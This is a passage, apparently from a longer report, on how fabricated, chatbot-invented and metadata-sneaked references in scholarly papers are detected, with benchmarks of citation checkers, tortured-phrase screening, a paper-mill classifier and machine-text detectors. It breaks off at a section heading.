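Many references have no identifier to look up. In Retraction Watch's *Librarian finds preposterous number of fake references* (2026), Chris Graf, who directs research integrity at Springer Nature, gave this as one reason detection is harder than it seems. Sometimes the author or the journal's style leaves the DOI out, or the work has none, as with many older books, theses and reports.

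The share of papers with a DOI differs a lot between fields. In Rao and Callison-Burch's set of papers from leading journals and conferences, every paper in medicine, materials science and quantum computing had a DOI. In artificial intelligence, only 70% of the highly cited papers and 82% of the little-cited ones did. Real reference lists have more entries without identifiers because they also include websites and books. The *Lancet* audit of biomedical papers, quoted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, could use only the 77% of references that had a PubMed ID.

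A missing identifier is almost no evidence against a reference, but it is also the easiest way for an invented reference to escape the check, whether or not anyone intended it. A journal could require a DOI for every reference that should have one, which would at least give its software something to look up. But authors in a hurry might ask a chatbot to fill in the missing DOIs, and the journal would then receive more references that pair real papers with invented DOIs.

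A journal with manuscripts containing several hundred references asked on Crossref's forum how to verify them (*Verifying References*, 2026). Crossref recommended searching by bibliographic details, which works without a DOI. Another user cautioned that such a search finds possible matches but does not prove that the cited work exists.

### Sneaked references

Investigators of citation manipulation have also compared the reference list in a paper with the list in its identifier record, which the publisher deposits at Crossref. In *Sneaked references*, Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2023) investigated a Hindawi journal article that had 107 citations and only 62 downloads less than two months after publication. Google Scholar showed no citations. Most of the 107 came from three journals published by Technoscience Academy, an Indian publisher, but the papers in those journals did not mention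 the article.

Somebody had added references to the papers' metadata, the records that describe each paper, before or during registration with Crossref. These references did not appear in the papers themselves. One paper had 7 references, but its Crossref record had 47. Crossref stores reference lists as publishers send them and does not check them against the papers. Dimensions, a citation database that takes data from Crossref, counted some of the added references.

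Besançon and colleagues first tried to trace individual references from one source to the next, but this was difficult because each source formats references differently. Instead, they compared counts, subtracting the number of references on the publisher's web page from the number at Crossref for each of 3,506 articles.

| Result | Articles | References on the web page | References at Crossref |
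|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 3,203 | 55,252 | 55,252 |
| More at Crossref | 230 | 4,426 | 10,404 |
| Fewer at Crossref | 73 | 957 | 180 |

The 230 articles in the second row had 5,978 surplus references, or 9.1% of all those registered for the three journals. Two scholars benefited most, with 3,103 and 1,564 extra citations. Besançon and colleagues call the total a lower bound because a count misses substitutions. For the paper with 7 references, Dimensions listed 13, which counts as a surplus of 6, but all 13 were sneaked and the original 7 were missing. Some of the surplus came from carelessness, since the publisher had registered one article's 150 references twice and another's 27 four times. So 5,978 is a lower bound for references that should not have been there, but not quite for deliberate manipulation.

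The comparison also found that Dimensions lacked at least 24,712 of the 60,635 references on the publisher's pages, about 41%. With so many real references missing, an invented one's absence from a citation database would be hard to notice.

A second, much larger case came to light in July 2024, when a reader noticed that a three-month-old article in the *International Journal of Innovative Science and Research Technology* had 237 citations. Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of metadata manipulations*, checked the journal's 4,077 DOIs and found at least 80,205 sneaked references in 2,782 records. All of them cited the journal's own articles, one of which received 6,059. When Crossref asked the publisher for an explanation, the replies showed that the manipulation was intentional, and Crossref began to revoke its membership.

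This time the team had to extract the reference lists from PDF files, and they tested three ways of comparing them with Crossref's. Comparing the number of references in each list overestimated the sneaked references by about 7%, because the extraction software had missed some of the real ones. The second method was to find the last real reference in Crossref's list and treat everything after it as sneaked, which worked because this publisher always put the additions at the end. The third was to search the full text of the paper for each registered reference and flag those with no close match. This method doesn't depend on the order of the references, and its total was within 1% of the second method's.

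The researchers then compared the number of references in the PDF with the number at Crossref for 47 million documents. Allowing for a 5% extraction error, they found about 4.2 million papers with fewer references in the PDF. They could not identify the extra references, partly because many references in the PDFs had no DOI. They had also overlooked references in supplementary files. Besançon and colleagues describe the attempt as ineffective, and the 4.2 million is not a count of manipulated papers. One dental journal they examined more closely had padded every list to exactly 155 references, always from the same set, apparently because somebody kept pasting new lists over an old one.

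All three methods look for differences between two versions of the same reference list. They usually miss invented references, which appear in both versions because the author puts them in the manuscript, the journal prints them, and the publisher deposits the printed list with Crossref. An identifier check can catch invented references, but it will normally pass sneaked and bought ones because they describe real works.

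Guillaume Cabanac, one of the investigators, has since appeared in an invented reference. Early in 2026, Google Scholar notified Cabanac of the citation, which was in a paper in the *International Dental Journal*. The reference's title resembled that of a preprint Cabanac had posted in 2021, but the journal was given as *Nature*, and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. One of the paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that the reference was a corrupted citation from a chatbot's suggestion, and the journal corrected it in March. Comparing the printed reference list with Crossref's would probably not have revealed the problem, but looking up the DOI showed at once that something was wrong.

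## Matching titles and authors against databases

A reference without a working identifier still has a title, authors, a venue and a year, and a program can search bibliographic databases for a work that fits them. Citation indexes have long used this method to match references to papers. A checker for fabricated references must also determine whether the closest match is the cited work.

### From a reference list to a verdict

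A checker first has to read the references. In *HalluCiteChecker*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) describe a free tool of the same name that does this in two steps. It first finds the reference list in a PDF, splits it into entries and rejoins any entry that runs over a page break. A small model then labels each word as part of the title, the author list, the date or one of 15 other fields. Mistakes at this stage affect the database search, because a title missing its second line may not match anything. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) found that a rule-based parser got author lists right 85.6% of the time, and that having a language model reread the same text raised this to 98.2%. A checker avoids most of these mistakes if it can read the authors' own bibliography file.

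The program then collects candidate records. *CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) searches one source at a time, starting with arXiv if the reference has an arXiv number, then Crossref, the academic search engine Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and finally the open web. *CiteAnchor* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) uses a similar sequence. If its first search finds no plausible match, it tries a simpler query, such as the title alone, in case a wrong author name caused the search to fail. On a set of 3,356 references, 87% needed no commercial search engine.

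Matching relies mainly on the title. Sakai and colleagues point out that references usually give the title in full, but often shorten authors' names to initials, replace most of the authors with "et al.", abbreviate the venue and leave out the identifier.

To compare two titles, these programs commonly use the edit distance, also called the Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one title into the other, where each change inserts, deletes or replaces one character. "Cat" becomes "coats" in two changes. Khajavi and colleagues put both titles in lower case, remove the punctuation and convert the distance into a percentage:

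similarity = 100 × (1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer title)

İlter counts a similarity of 85% or more as a match and anything from 50% to 85% as a partial match. İlter calls a reference "not found" only if every look-up worked and no record reached 50%. Sakai and colleagues use a single cut-off of 90%. Any cut-off must be below 100%, because authors mistype titles, databases drop accents and symbols, and papers change slightly between preprint and publication.

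İlter added three safeguards after looking at a pilot sample. Every substantive word of five or more letters in the cited title must have a close counterpart in the record's title. If one title has a subtitle and the other doesn't, the program compares the parts separately. When it can isolate the cited title, it never compares a record with the whole reference, because a conference's name could then match a volume of its proceedings.

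Programs check the other fields after the title. When a reference doesn't match at first, İlter's program searches again and compares the surnames of the record's first three authors with the cited list. Tong and colleagues sort each field into agreement, conflict or missing evidence, so a database record without a venue neither confirms nor contradicts the cited venue. Their program treats extra names in a reference as an error only when two independent records lack those names, because large databases often hold incomplete author lists. Li and colleagues leave some cases to a person, such as when a reference lists "Kate" and the database lists "Katherine".

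Year and venue are weaker evidence, because a preprint and its published version can differ in both. Sometimes even the title and authors change, as happened with *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation checkers by Kim, Brendel and Reizinger. Tong and colleagues cite it as the work of Reizinger and Brendel, with the subtitle "Diagnosing three failure modes in LLM citation verifiers". The current version has a different subtitle and a new first author. A program that compares the older reference with the current record will find the same kind of mismatch that a chimeric reference produces. İlter's comparison with first-version titles reduces the risk of such a false alarm.

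### Three false versions of one paper

In 2021 John Jumper, Richard Evans, Alexander Pritzel and colleagues published "Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold" in *Nature*. The title has 59 characters, counting spaces.

Suppose a false reference lists the correct authors but changes "structure" to "function" in the title. That takes seven character changes, so the similarity is 100 × (1 − 7/59), or 88.1%. A second false reference keeps the title but lists three invented authors, Carter, Novak and Ito. A third lists the same invented authors, and its title ends "with deep attention networks" instead of "with AlphaFold". That takes 20 changes, and the false title is the longer of the two at 73 characters, so the similarity is 100 × (1 − 20/73), or 72.6%. The first row of the table adds a genuine reference in which the author typed "acurate" and "predicton".

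| Reference | Title similarity | 85% rule | 90% rule | Every long word has a counterpart | First three authors agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two typing errors | 96.6% | Match | Match | Yes | Yes |
| Altered title | 88.1% | Match | No match | No ("function") | Yes |
| Altered authors | 100% | Match | Match | Yes | No |
| Both altered | 72.6% | Partial match | No match | No ("attention", "networks") | No |

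The 85% rule alone accepts a paper about protein function that Jumper and colleagues never wrote. Raising the cut-off to 90% catches this fake, but a similar change can still pass in a longer title. In a title of 100 characters, ten can change before the similarity drops below 90%. İlter's word-by-word rule doesn't have this weakness.

Comparing titles cannot detect the altered authors, but comparing author names easily does here, because all three are wrong. In Topaz and colleagues' experiment, however, the usual fault was a correct first author followed by invented ones. A reference to "Jumper, Novak and Ito" would match on one surname in three, and whether the program flags it depends on how much disagreement the programmer allows.

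The last row, where both title and authors are wrong, can be harder to catch than it looks, because comparing authors works only if the search finds the AlphaFold paper. The more a title has changed, the less likely that is. In İlter's audit, eight of the 13 fabricated references fell between 50% and 85%, where a careless reader would take them for real works with small errors. Comparing authors flagged only two of the nine chimeric references, and five of the other seven had titles so altered that the search no longer found the real work.

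### A method built to forgive errors

Citation indexes, and the investigators who use them to study paper mills, match references for a different purpose. They try to credit as many references as possible to the right record, since even bought citations are to real works. As Tong and colleagues note, reference matching in bibliometrics (the statistical study of publications) combines the variant and misspelled references to one work. By that standard, the second false AlphaFold reference is a successful match, because the index finds the right title and adds one to Jumper's citation count.

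So searching and scoring work almost unchanged for fabricated references, but the rule for accepting a match has to change. A rule tolerant enough to accept a badly typed reference will also accept a chimeric one. A checker therefore has to keep looking for conflicts after it has found a good match, which is rarely necessary when building an index.

A failed match is also more serious in a check for fabrication than in a citation index, because it can lead to an accusation rather than one uncounted citation. Gaps in the database that made citation counts slightly too low therefore matter much more in such a check.

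### Tests on references with known answers

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free tools on the reference lists of three documents. They had checked all 104 references by hand and judged 33 problematic and 71 real. In the table, sensitivity is the share of the 33 problematic references that a tool flagged, and specificity is the share of the 71 real ones that it did not flag.

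| Tool | Problematic references flagged | Real references flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 | 36 of 71 | 97.0% | 49.3% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 | 34 of 71 | 93.9% | 52.1% |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 | 28 of 71 | 87.9% | 60.6% |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 | 53 of 71 | 72.7% | 25.4% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 | 20 of 71 | 54.5% | 71.8% |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference, but it also flagged half of the real ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly half of the problematic references. Hallucinator had the highest share of correct flags, but that was only 29 of 57, in documents where almost a third of the references were problematic. In an ordinary paper, where hardly any are, a much smaller share of its flags would be correct.

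The design of the tools explains some of this. HalluCiteChecker compares only titles, so it cannot detect wrong authors. HalRef is designed for PDFs in the layout of one family of computational linguistics conferences, and may have parsed the others incorrectly. Badalova and Mayr also blame faulty extraction from PDFs, limited database coverage and restrictions on automated queries.

The test is small, though. With only 71 real references, RefChecker's true specificity could plausibly be anywhere between about 38% and 61%, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from one document. "Problematic" also covers wrong titles, mismatched authors and venues, bad DOIs, references that nobody could verify, and mistakes about whether a work had been published. A tool that finds all of these is useful to a copy-editor, but its sensitivity to works that don't exist could be higher or lower than the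 table suggests.

*CiteAudit* offers a much larger test, with 6,475 real references and 2,967 fake ones. The researchers made 2,500 of the fakes by altering genuine records, for example by swapping a keyword in the title, adding or removing an author, changing the conference or inventing a DOI. The other 467 are errors they found in actual manuscripts and confirmed by hand. They grouped these with 2,889 of the real references.

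The same researchers built a checker that passes each reference through up to five programs. The first extracts the fields from the PDF, and the second looks for the reference among those already verified. If it isn't there, a third searches Google and reads the top results, and a fourth compares them with the reference field by field. If that doesn't confirm the reference, a fifth searches Google Scholar and publishers' pages, and the fourth repeats the comparison. The checker labels a reference fake if any main field conflicts, with some allowance for name formats and preprints.

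On the altered records, the checker had a sensitivity of 97.1% and a specificity of 96.2%. On the references from real manuscripts, it caught 444 of the 467 fakes and wrongly flagged 149 of the 2,889 real references. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that the checker caught all 467 fakes with 100 false alarms, but the paper's current text gives 444 and 149.

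Tong and colleagues reran this checker with other language models in place of the original Gemini 3 Flash and compared it with their own checker. All the rows below are for references from real manuscripts.

| Checker | Language model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit, as published | Gemini 3 Flash | 95.1% | 94.8% |
| CiteAudit, rerun | GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.3% | 95.8% |
| CiteAudit, rerun | OpenResearcher-30B | 47.5% | 86.9% |
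| CiteAnchor | GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.9% | 98.1% |
| CiteAnchor | OpenResearcher-30B | 82.2% | 95.6% |
| Plain question, no search | GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.7% | 98.1% |

CiteAudit's sensitivity depends heavily on which model it uses. Tong and colleagues point out that its instructions were developed for Gemini 3 Flash, so the published score partly reflects how well they suit that model. CiteAnchor does about equally well with a large commercial model and with a small one that a conference could run on its own computers. It makes 80% of its decisions by fixed rules and uses the language model only for unclear cases. The model in the last row, which worked from memory, let three-quarters of the fakes through.

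The test also shows that clean data are much easier to check. Without any special checker, the older model GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the altered-records set, which came from official bibliography files. It flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 real references from manuscripts. The manuscript references have the missing fields, odd abbreviations and typing errors of ordinary reference lists.

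### What the tests count as fake

Most of the fakes from real manuscripts in *CiteAudit* refer to works that exist. Tong and colleagues checked 423 of the 467 by hand and traced 252 to a single real work, but could not trace the other 171 to any one work. In 185 of the 252, only the authors were wrong. One lists ten authors for ATOM3D, a collection of molecular data, and seven of them are not among its 13 actual authors. A sensitivity of 95% on this set therefore largely reflects detection of wrong author lists, and a study that counted only non-existent works would need a separate figure.

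Li and colleagues took the broad definition further. They built a set of 2,450 references from real records, and 1,156 of these contain an error in a single field, such as the year, the venue or the page numbers. Their checker, CiteTracer, flagged all but two of the 1,156. It also wrongly flagged 34 of 1,023 real references when it read them from bibliography files, and 69 of 1,015 when it extracted the same references from PDFs, the format that editors usually receive.

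They also tested Hallucinator, one of the tools in Badalova and Mayr's comparison, and got almost the opposite result. When given bibliography files, it caught only 24.5% of the errors but correctly accepted 97.0% of the real references. Its sensitivity was low mainly because its results depend on the title and authors, and about two-thirds of the errors in Li and colleagues' set are in other fields. The higher specificity probably comes from the clean records of well-indexed papers. Editors can't use either pair of numbers to predict how the tool will perform on new manuscripts.

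Li and colleagues tested CiteTracer on 957 references from actual submissions, all of which two conferences had identified as fabricated when they rejected the papers. CiteTracer flagged 929 and marked the other 28 for human review. This is good evidence that it finds the kind of reference that gets papers rejected. The test doesn't measure false alarms, because the set contains no real references.

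*CiteCheck* separates the two kinds of error, which makes its results easier to interpret. Khajavi and colleagues started with 982 references to physics papers and had a language model corrupt about two-thirds of them. Some became invented papers on the same subject, and others kept most of the title but got a wrong author, year or identifier. The checker finds the closest real record for each reference, has a language model score how well the two match from 0 to 10, and uses two cut-offs to classify the reference as correct, slightly wrong or fabricated. Khajavi and colleagues set the cut-offs on 190 references and tested them on the other 792.

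CiteCheck's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number out of 100, was 98.3 on the invented papers but only 81.7 on the slightly wrong references, which it often confused with correct ones. Wholly invented papers are easy to detect when the databases cover the field well, as they do here, where 85% of the original references linked to arXiv. The invented papers were also easier to catch than İlter's chimeric references because their titles, authors, years and identifiers were all new.

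Kim and colleagues found the same weaknesses in language models that judge references from memory. Their set has 2,526 entries with 14 kinds of error. Almost every model had the most trouble with titles that differ from a real one by a word or two and with real titles paired with another paper's authors. These errors resemble the first two false AlphaFold references. Kim and colleagues also show that a different checker ranks first if flagging a real work with wrong details counts as a false accusation.

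Some checkers also suggest what the author meant to cite, but these suggestions can be wrong. When Tong and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna web search and the 171 untraceable references, it correctly rejected the reference without proposing a replacement only 31% of the time, compared with 92.4% for CiteAnchor. An editor who accepts a bad suggestion replaces an invented work with a real one that the author may never have read, and later checks that the cited work exists will not catch the error.

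### Works that the databases lack

Giving a language model access to databases can make it worse at recognising real references. When Kim and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge references from memory, it wrongly flagged about 13% of the real ones. This rose to 43% when it could use a checking tool up to five times per reference. They found that models with such tools tend to flag a reference as soon as one source has no match. But Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv each lack works that the others have, so a real paper is often missing from one of them. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if it is missing from several databases or if a record contradicts it, and sending the rest to a person.

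The choice of databases also determines which subjects a tool can check. HalluCiteChecker comes with lists of papers from arXiv, DBLP (a bibliography of computer science) and the ACL Anthology (an archive of computational linguistics). The lists are stored on the user's computer, so nobody has to send a confidential manuscript to an outside service. A linguistics conference could use the tool as it is, but on a history paper it would flag nearly every reference until somebody added a suitable database.

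Books are harder to match than articles because the publisher's name and the year vary between editions. Many textbooks also share a title, so a perfect title score is weak evidence that the right book has been found. CiteAnchor searches Google Books as well as the usual databases, allows for differences between editions, and requires enough agreement on both title and authors before it identifies a book. When Tong and colleagues made it treat books and web pages like papers, its F1 score fell from 84.1 to 76.1. But only four of the 423 fakes they studied are books, so the test provides little evidence of how well the special rules for books work.

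Theses, workshop papers and technical reports are often not in any index. İlter had to look for many of them by hand and found 19 real works that automatic searches had missed. A thesis may exist only on a university library's website, under a title that its author later reused for an article with different co-authors.

Translated titles make articles from journals in other languages harder to match. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity is "Zur Elektrodynamik bewegter Körper", but English-speaking authors usually cite it as "On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies". The two titles have a similarity of 41%, so a program that has only the German record will report the paper as not found. Famous papers have records in several languages, but an article in a small Turkish or Brazilian journal may have one record or none. Names written in another alphabet can also have several correct spellings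 in English.

The tests above provide little evidence about such works. Kim and colleagues' main set consists of English-language entries from five machine-learning conferences, and Khajavi and colleagues cover only physics. Li and colleagues went slightly beyond these fields with 1,000 biomedical references, on which CiteTracer was 97.5% accurate. But they took these references from PubMed and two similar services, so every original was already in a database. Specificity in a field that relies on books or on journals in other languages could be much lower than any of these papers report.

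Web pages, software, datasets and blog posts, which librarians call grey literature, have no standard record to compare with. İlter puts references to them in a separate category and leaves them out of the fabrication rate, and CiteTracer sends them to a person. CiteAnchor follows the cited address, or looks for an archived copy if the page has gone, and compares what it finds with the reference. Even then, authorship can be unclear. Li and colleagues credit Hallucinator to Gianluca Stringhini, while Badalova and Mayr credit the same software repository to G. Bianchini.

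Searching the whole web fills many of these gaps, but it can also turn up the fabricated reference itself. Tong and colleagues give the example of "A survey on efficient deployment of large language models", by Chen Zhu and others, with an arXiv number that belongs to a different paper. CiteAudit's checker accepted it because it matched the title and authors on a web page that only repeated the reference. CiteAnchor rejected it because it requires a record of the work itself and ignores Google Scholar's stub entries.

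## Signals in the wording

Identifier checks and database searches compare a reference with an outside record, so they work poorly when that record is missing. Paper-mill investigators also use methods that need only the text. These have exposed thousands of suspect papers but are much less useful for deciding whether a particular reference is genuine.

### Tortured phrases

Tortured phrases come from text spinners, websites that disguise copied text by replacing words with synonyms, even within technical terms. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) described these phrases, mainly in computer science, in *Tortured phrases*. Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer than LLMs* (2026) quotes a paper on coronary arteries in which heart failure became "cardiovascular breakdown" and magnetic resonance became "attractive resonance". Publishers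 are still retracting such papers. In October 2026 IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 conference papers, including one about "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes", meaning smart grids and smart homes (Retraction Watch, *‘Cerebral torment’*, 2026).

Language models don't seem to produce tortured phrases. Sage suggested in its retraction notice for the coronary paper that such phrases can be a sign of an LLM. Cabanac objected that the paper came out in February 2022, months before ChatGPT, and that investigators had reproduced tortured phrases with a spinner called Spinbot but not with LLMs. Sage corrected the notice in January 2026. The investigators' result makes sense because a model writes likely continuations, and the established term is nearly always the most likely one. Cabanac thinks models may still one day pick up the phrases from the many papers that contain them.

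Cabanac's Problematic Paper Screener searches about 130 million publications for known phrases. It stores each phrase as a "fingerprint", a query that it sends to the Dimensions database. Some queries add a condition. For example, one in the screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* matches only articles that contain both "profound learning" and "deep learning". Others find words that are close together but not adjacent, according to the screener's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Readers send in new phrases, and people assess the flagged papers and report problems on PubPeer.

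The list of tortured phrases has grown quickly. In October 2021 it had 276 phrases, found in 1,694 papers, according to Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2022) in *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment*. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025) reports 6,545 phrases and 18,582 documents for February 2025. A year later Retraction Watch put the number of phrases at more than 8,000.

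The 18,582 articles can't be all those with a match, because one fingerprint alone, "surface region" in an article that also has "surface area", retrieves 38,686. The figure probably comes from a stricter list. As of June 2026, the Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector* shows only articles with at least five tortured phrases or one obvious one, such as "sign to clamor" for "signal to noise". These are 3% of all articles with a match. If the proportion was similar in 2025, roughly 600,000 articles had at least one match.

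A single match means little. In 2021, when the list had 550 phrases, CNRS News reported that at least 98% of articles with two or more of them were plagiarism. The list now includes milder phrases, such as "information mining" for "data mining", which an author might write without any software. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) argues that tortured phrases don't come from writing English as a second language. The argument is convincing for "shrewd homes" but less so for "information mining". The same paper quotes so many tortured phrases that its author expects the screener to flag it and a human assessor to clear it.

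The screener also misses papers, because it can only find phrases that somebody has already noticed and listed. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) reports tortured phrases in 2 of 101 sampled papers, which puts the true share between 0.2% and 7%. The screener found only nine more among the 7,375 papers from the original search, or about 0.1%. Coverage is even thinner outside science and engineering. Only 42 of the 6,545 phrases in the 2025 list came from the humanities and social sciences.

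Even so, the method works well enough that Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and other large publishers use it, and Cabanac, in *Problematic Paper Screener*, says it contributed to more than 1,000 retractions. An editor can read a flagged phrase and judge it, which later classifiers don't allow.

### A classifier trained on retracted papers

Paper mills often write manuscripts from templates, changing the gene or the type of cancer each time. In a *BMJ* study, *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) adapted BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, to recognise such templates from titles and abstracts. They trained, tuned and tested it on 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted as suspected mill products and 2,202 controls presumed genuine. The model scores each sentence separately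 and averages the scores.

The researchers set aside 551 of these papers for a test, and the program classified 91% of them correctly. It flagged 239 of 276 mill papers and passed 263 of 275 controls. A second test used 3,094 papers that specialists in image manipulation had listed as suspect and 3,100 new controls. Accuracy was 93%, with 87% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The program also flagged 72% of 873 papers in which other researchers had found problems with cell lines or genetic sequences, although it had no information about those problems.

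Scancar and colleagues then ran it on 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 261,245, or 9.87%. The share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s.

The share of these flags that are false depends on how common mill papers are. Scancar and colleagues estimate that about 30% would be false if mills produced 10% of cancer papers. An earlier estimate for biomedicine as a whole was 3%, and at that rate, by the same calculation, about 60% of the flags would be false. Both figures use the specificity from the first test. With the second test's specificity of 99%, about 8% of flags would be false at the 10% rate and about 24% at the 3% rate.

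The program also flagged 36% of papers from Chinese institutions, but only 2% of those from the United States. Scancar and colleagues considered whether it had learned to recognise Chinese scientific English. They were partly reassured because 90% of the mill papers it missed came from China, compared with 47% of all papers in the two tests. But half of the test papers were mill papers, and the controls came mostly from Nordic countries, Taiwan and four elite journals. Roughly nine in ten of the mill papers must therefore have been Chinese, so a 90% share of the misses is about what we would expect by chance. The controls included hardly any ordinary Chinese papers, so we can't estimate from these tests how often the program wrongly flags one.

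Three journals now use the program on incoming cancer manuscripts. It can't explain its scores, and a person makes every final decision.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Other programs estimate whether a language model wrote a text. Their poor reputation dates largely from 2023. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) summarises a study from that year in which one of seven detectors labelled nearly 98% of English-test essays by Chinese students as machine-written. The detectors rarely misclassified texts by native speakers.

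The leading commercial detectors now do far better on human writing. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged virtually no essays as machine-written in the three admissions cycles before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. They counted an essay as machine-written only if GPTZero labelled it "AI written" with high confidence, but their main results were similar with looser thresholds, such as also counting essays labelled "mixed".

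*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested another commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 web pages from a control period. Pangram flagged two of them, while a free detector flagged 1,593, almost 8%. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 machine-written texts, though 200 human texts are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of around 1%.

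A low false-positive rate usually means a detector misses more machine text. In a benchmark of languages other than English, Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of the machine-written texts, while the free detector caught only 36.3%. An author who has a chatbot rewrite a few paragraphs is harder to catch than one who submits text written entirely by a chatbot.

Academic manuscripts by non-native writers are the most relevant test for a journal, and here the recent evidence covers only free detectors. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used 135,389 documents from an English editing company, where one of them works. They had each document before and after a native speaker edited it. For documents from 2018 to 2022, which they treat as human-written, some of the 13 detectors were almost always wrong and others almost never:

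| Detector | Wrongly flagged before editing | Wrongly flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Paying an editor makes MAGE less likely to falsely flag a manuscript and Fast-DetectGPT more likely to, although the author and the content stay the same. The table doesn't measure bias, because Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison. Binoculars' score of zero doesn't show that it is a good detector, since a program that never flags anything would also score zero.

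The earlier finding that detectors regularly mistake non-native writers for machines no longer holds for GPTZero on application essays, but a journal can't safely assume the same of a free program it has downloaded. There is less evidence about other groups. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) mentions only anecdotal reports that people and detectors mistake autistic writers' style for a model's.

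### Why a single reference reveals so little

All these methods need a fair amount of text. Scancar and colleagues discarded abstracts of fewer than 250 tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks). Turnitin, which sells a detector, suggests at least 300 words. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* reports that Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below that minimum. References are much shorter. The one for Jumper and colleagues' AlphaFold paper, for example, has about 20 words.

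An author also has little freedom in writing a reference. The journal's style guide fixes the order of the parts, the punctuation, and often the abbreviation of the journal's name and the number of authors to list. A careful scientist and a language model that follow the same guide will format a reference the same way. Only the names and the title can vary much, and titles in a specialised field resemble one another. Submitting the whole reference list gives a detector more words, but most of them are still names, numbers and abbreviations in a fixed order.

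Several of the detectors that Park and colleagues tested rate text as machine-like when a language model can easily predict it, so they may rate a genuine reference to a classic paper as more suspicious than an invented one with an unusual combination of surnames. A model can predict a famous text because its training data contained many copies. This is probably why detection software once rated the US Declaration of Independence as 98.51% machine-written, a case that Dominy recalls from 2024. Niimi's results suggest that references to famous papers are just as familiar to models.

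Tortured phrases don't help identify model output either, because a model that invents a title uses the field's normal terms. They can, however, appear in references to real works. If an author puts a whole paper through a spinner, including the reference list, the titles may come out mangled. A correct reference can also contain a tortured phrase, as in the 2022 article by Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, "'Bosom peril' is not 'breast cancer'". Any paper that cites it has both "bosom" and "breast" in its reference list, and one of the screener's fingerprints searches for that combination.

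Screening programs may skip references. In 2025, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues, in *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, tested a version of the screener that ignores reference lists, figures and tables. They checked 200 results and found 52 misses, some caused by those omissions, and they recommend testing the program with references included. Including references would find more spun papers but would not find more invented works.

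If the BMJ classifier flagged a title in a reference list as typical of a paper mill, the author would most likely have cited a paper mill article that exists, so the flag would be weak evidence that the reference was fabricated.

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text could not establish whether a reference is real, because a chatbot can format an accurate reference and a person can make one up. Badalova and Mayr consider programs such as Pangram unsuitable for judging references because these programs check neither existence nor bibliographic details. Inist, a French research-information institute that uses the screener's fingerprints, has a separate tool, bibCheck, for finding retracted and nonexistent works in bibliographies.

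### Clues that remain in the reference list

The Problematic Paper Screener searches papers for a few fixed strings. It finds "!!! INVALID CITATION !!!" in 1,524 papers, most likely because of an error in the reference manager EndNote that nobody noticed before publication. It also looks for the names of 39 hijacked journals, whose titles impostors have taken over to sell publication. One of them, the *Turkish Journal of Computer and Mathematics Education*, appears in 2,385 papers. A real article by Vickers on animal communication appears in 1,690, most of which don't cite it appropriately, according to the screener. These searches find carelessness, dubious sources and irrelevant citations because the same strings recur, whereas references invented by language models rarely match those already in print.

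Placeholder names are a better sign of invention. The "John Smith and Jane Doe" reference in a NeurIPS paper is suspicious at a glance, and so is any entry whose author is "Firstname Lastname" or "A. Author". A program can easily search for a short list of such names. The list should not include names that are merely common. İlter's REPE reference had invented authors named Zhang, Chen and Zhao, but a rule against surnames like these would flag enormous numbers of real papers, most of them by Chinese authors.

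Another clue, which appears in İlter's sample, is the same unfamiliar co-authors on several entries. A model that invents a trio of authors for one reference can easily repeat it in the next. A checker can collect the references that failed a title search and compare their author lists. Repetition is suspicious if the databases hold no paper by the supposed team, and particularly if the supposed papers are on unrelated subjects. Repetition alone proves nothing, because research groups publish together for years and authors cite their own groups.

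Either clue justifies searching for the work by hand, because an obscure report by a real John Smith and Jane Doe may exist.

### Deciding what to check first

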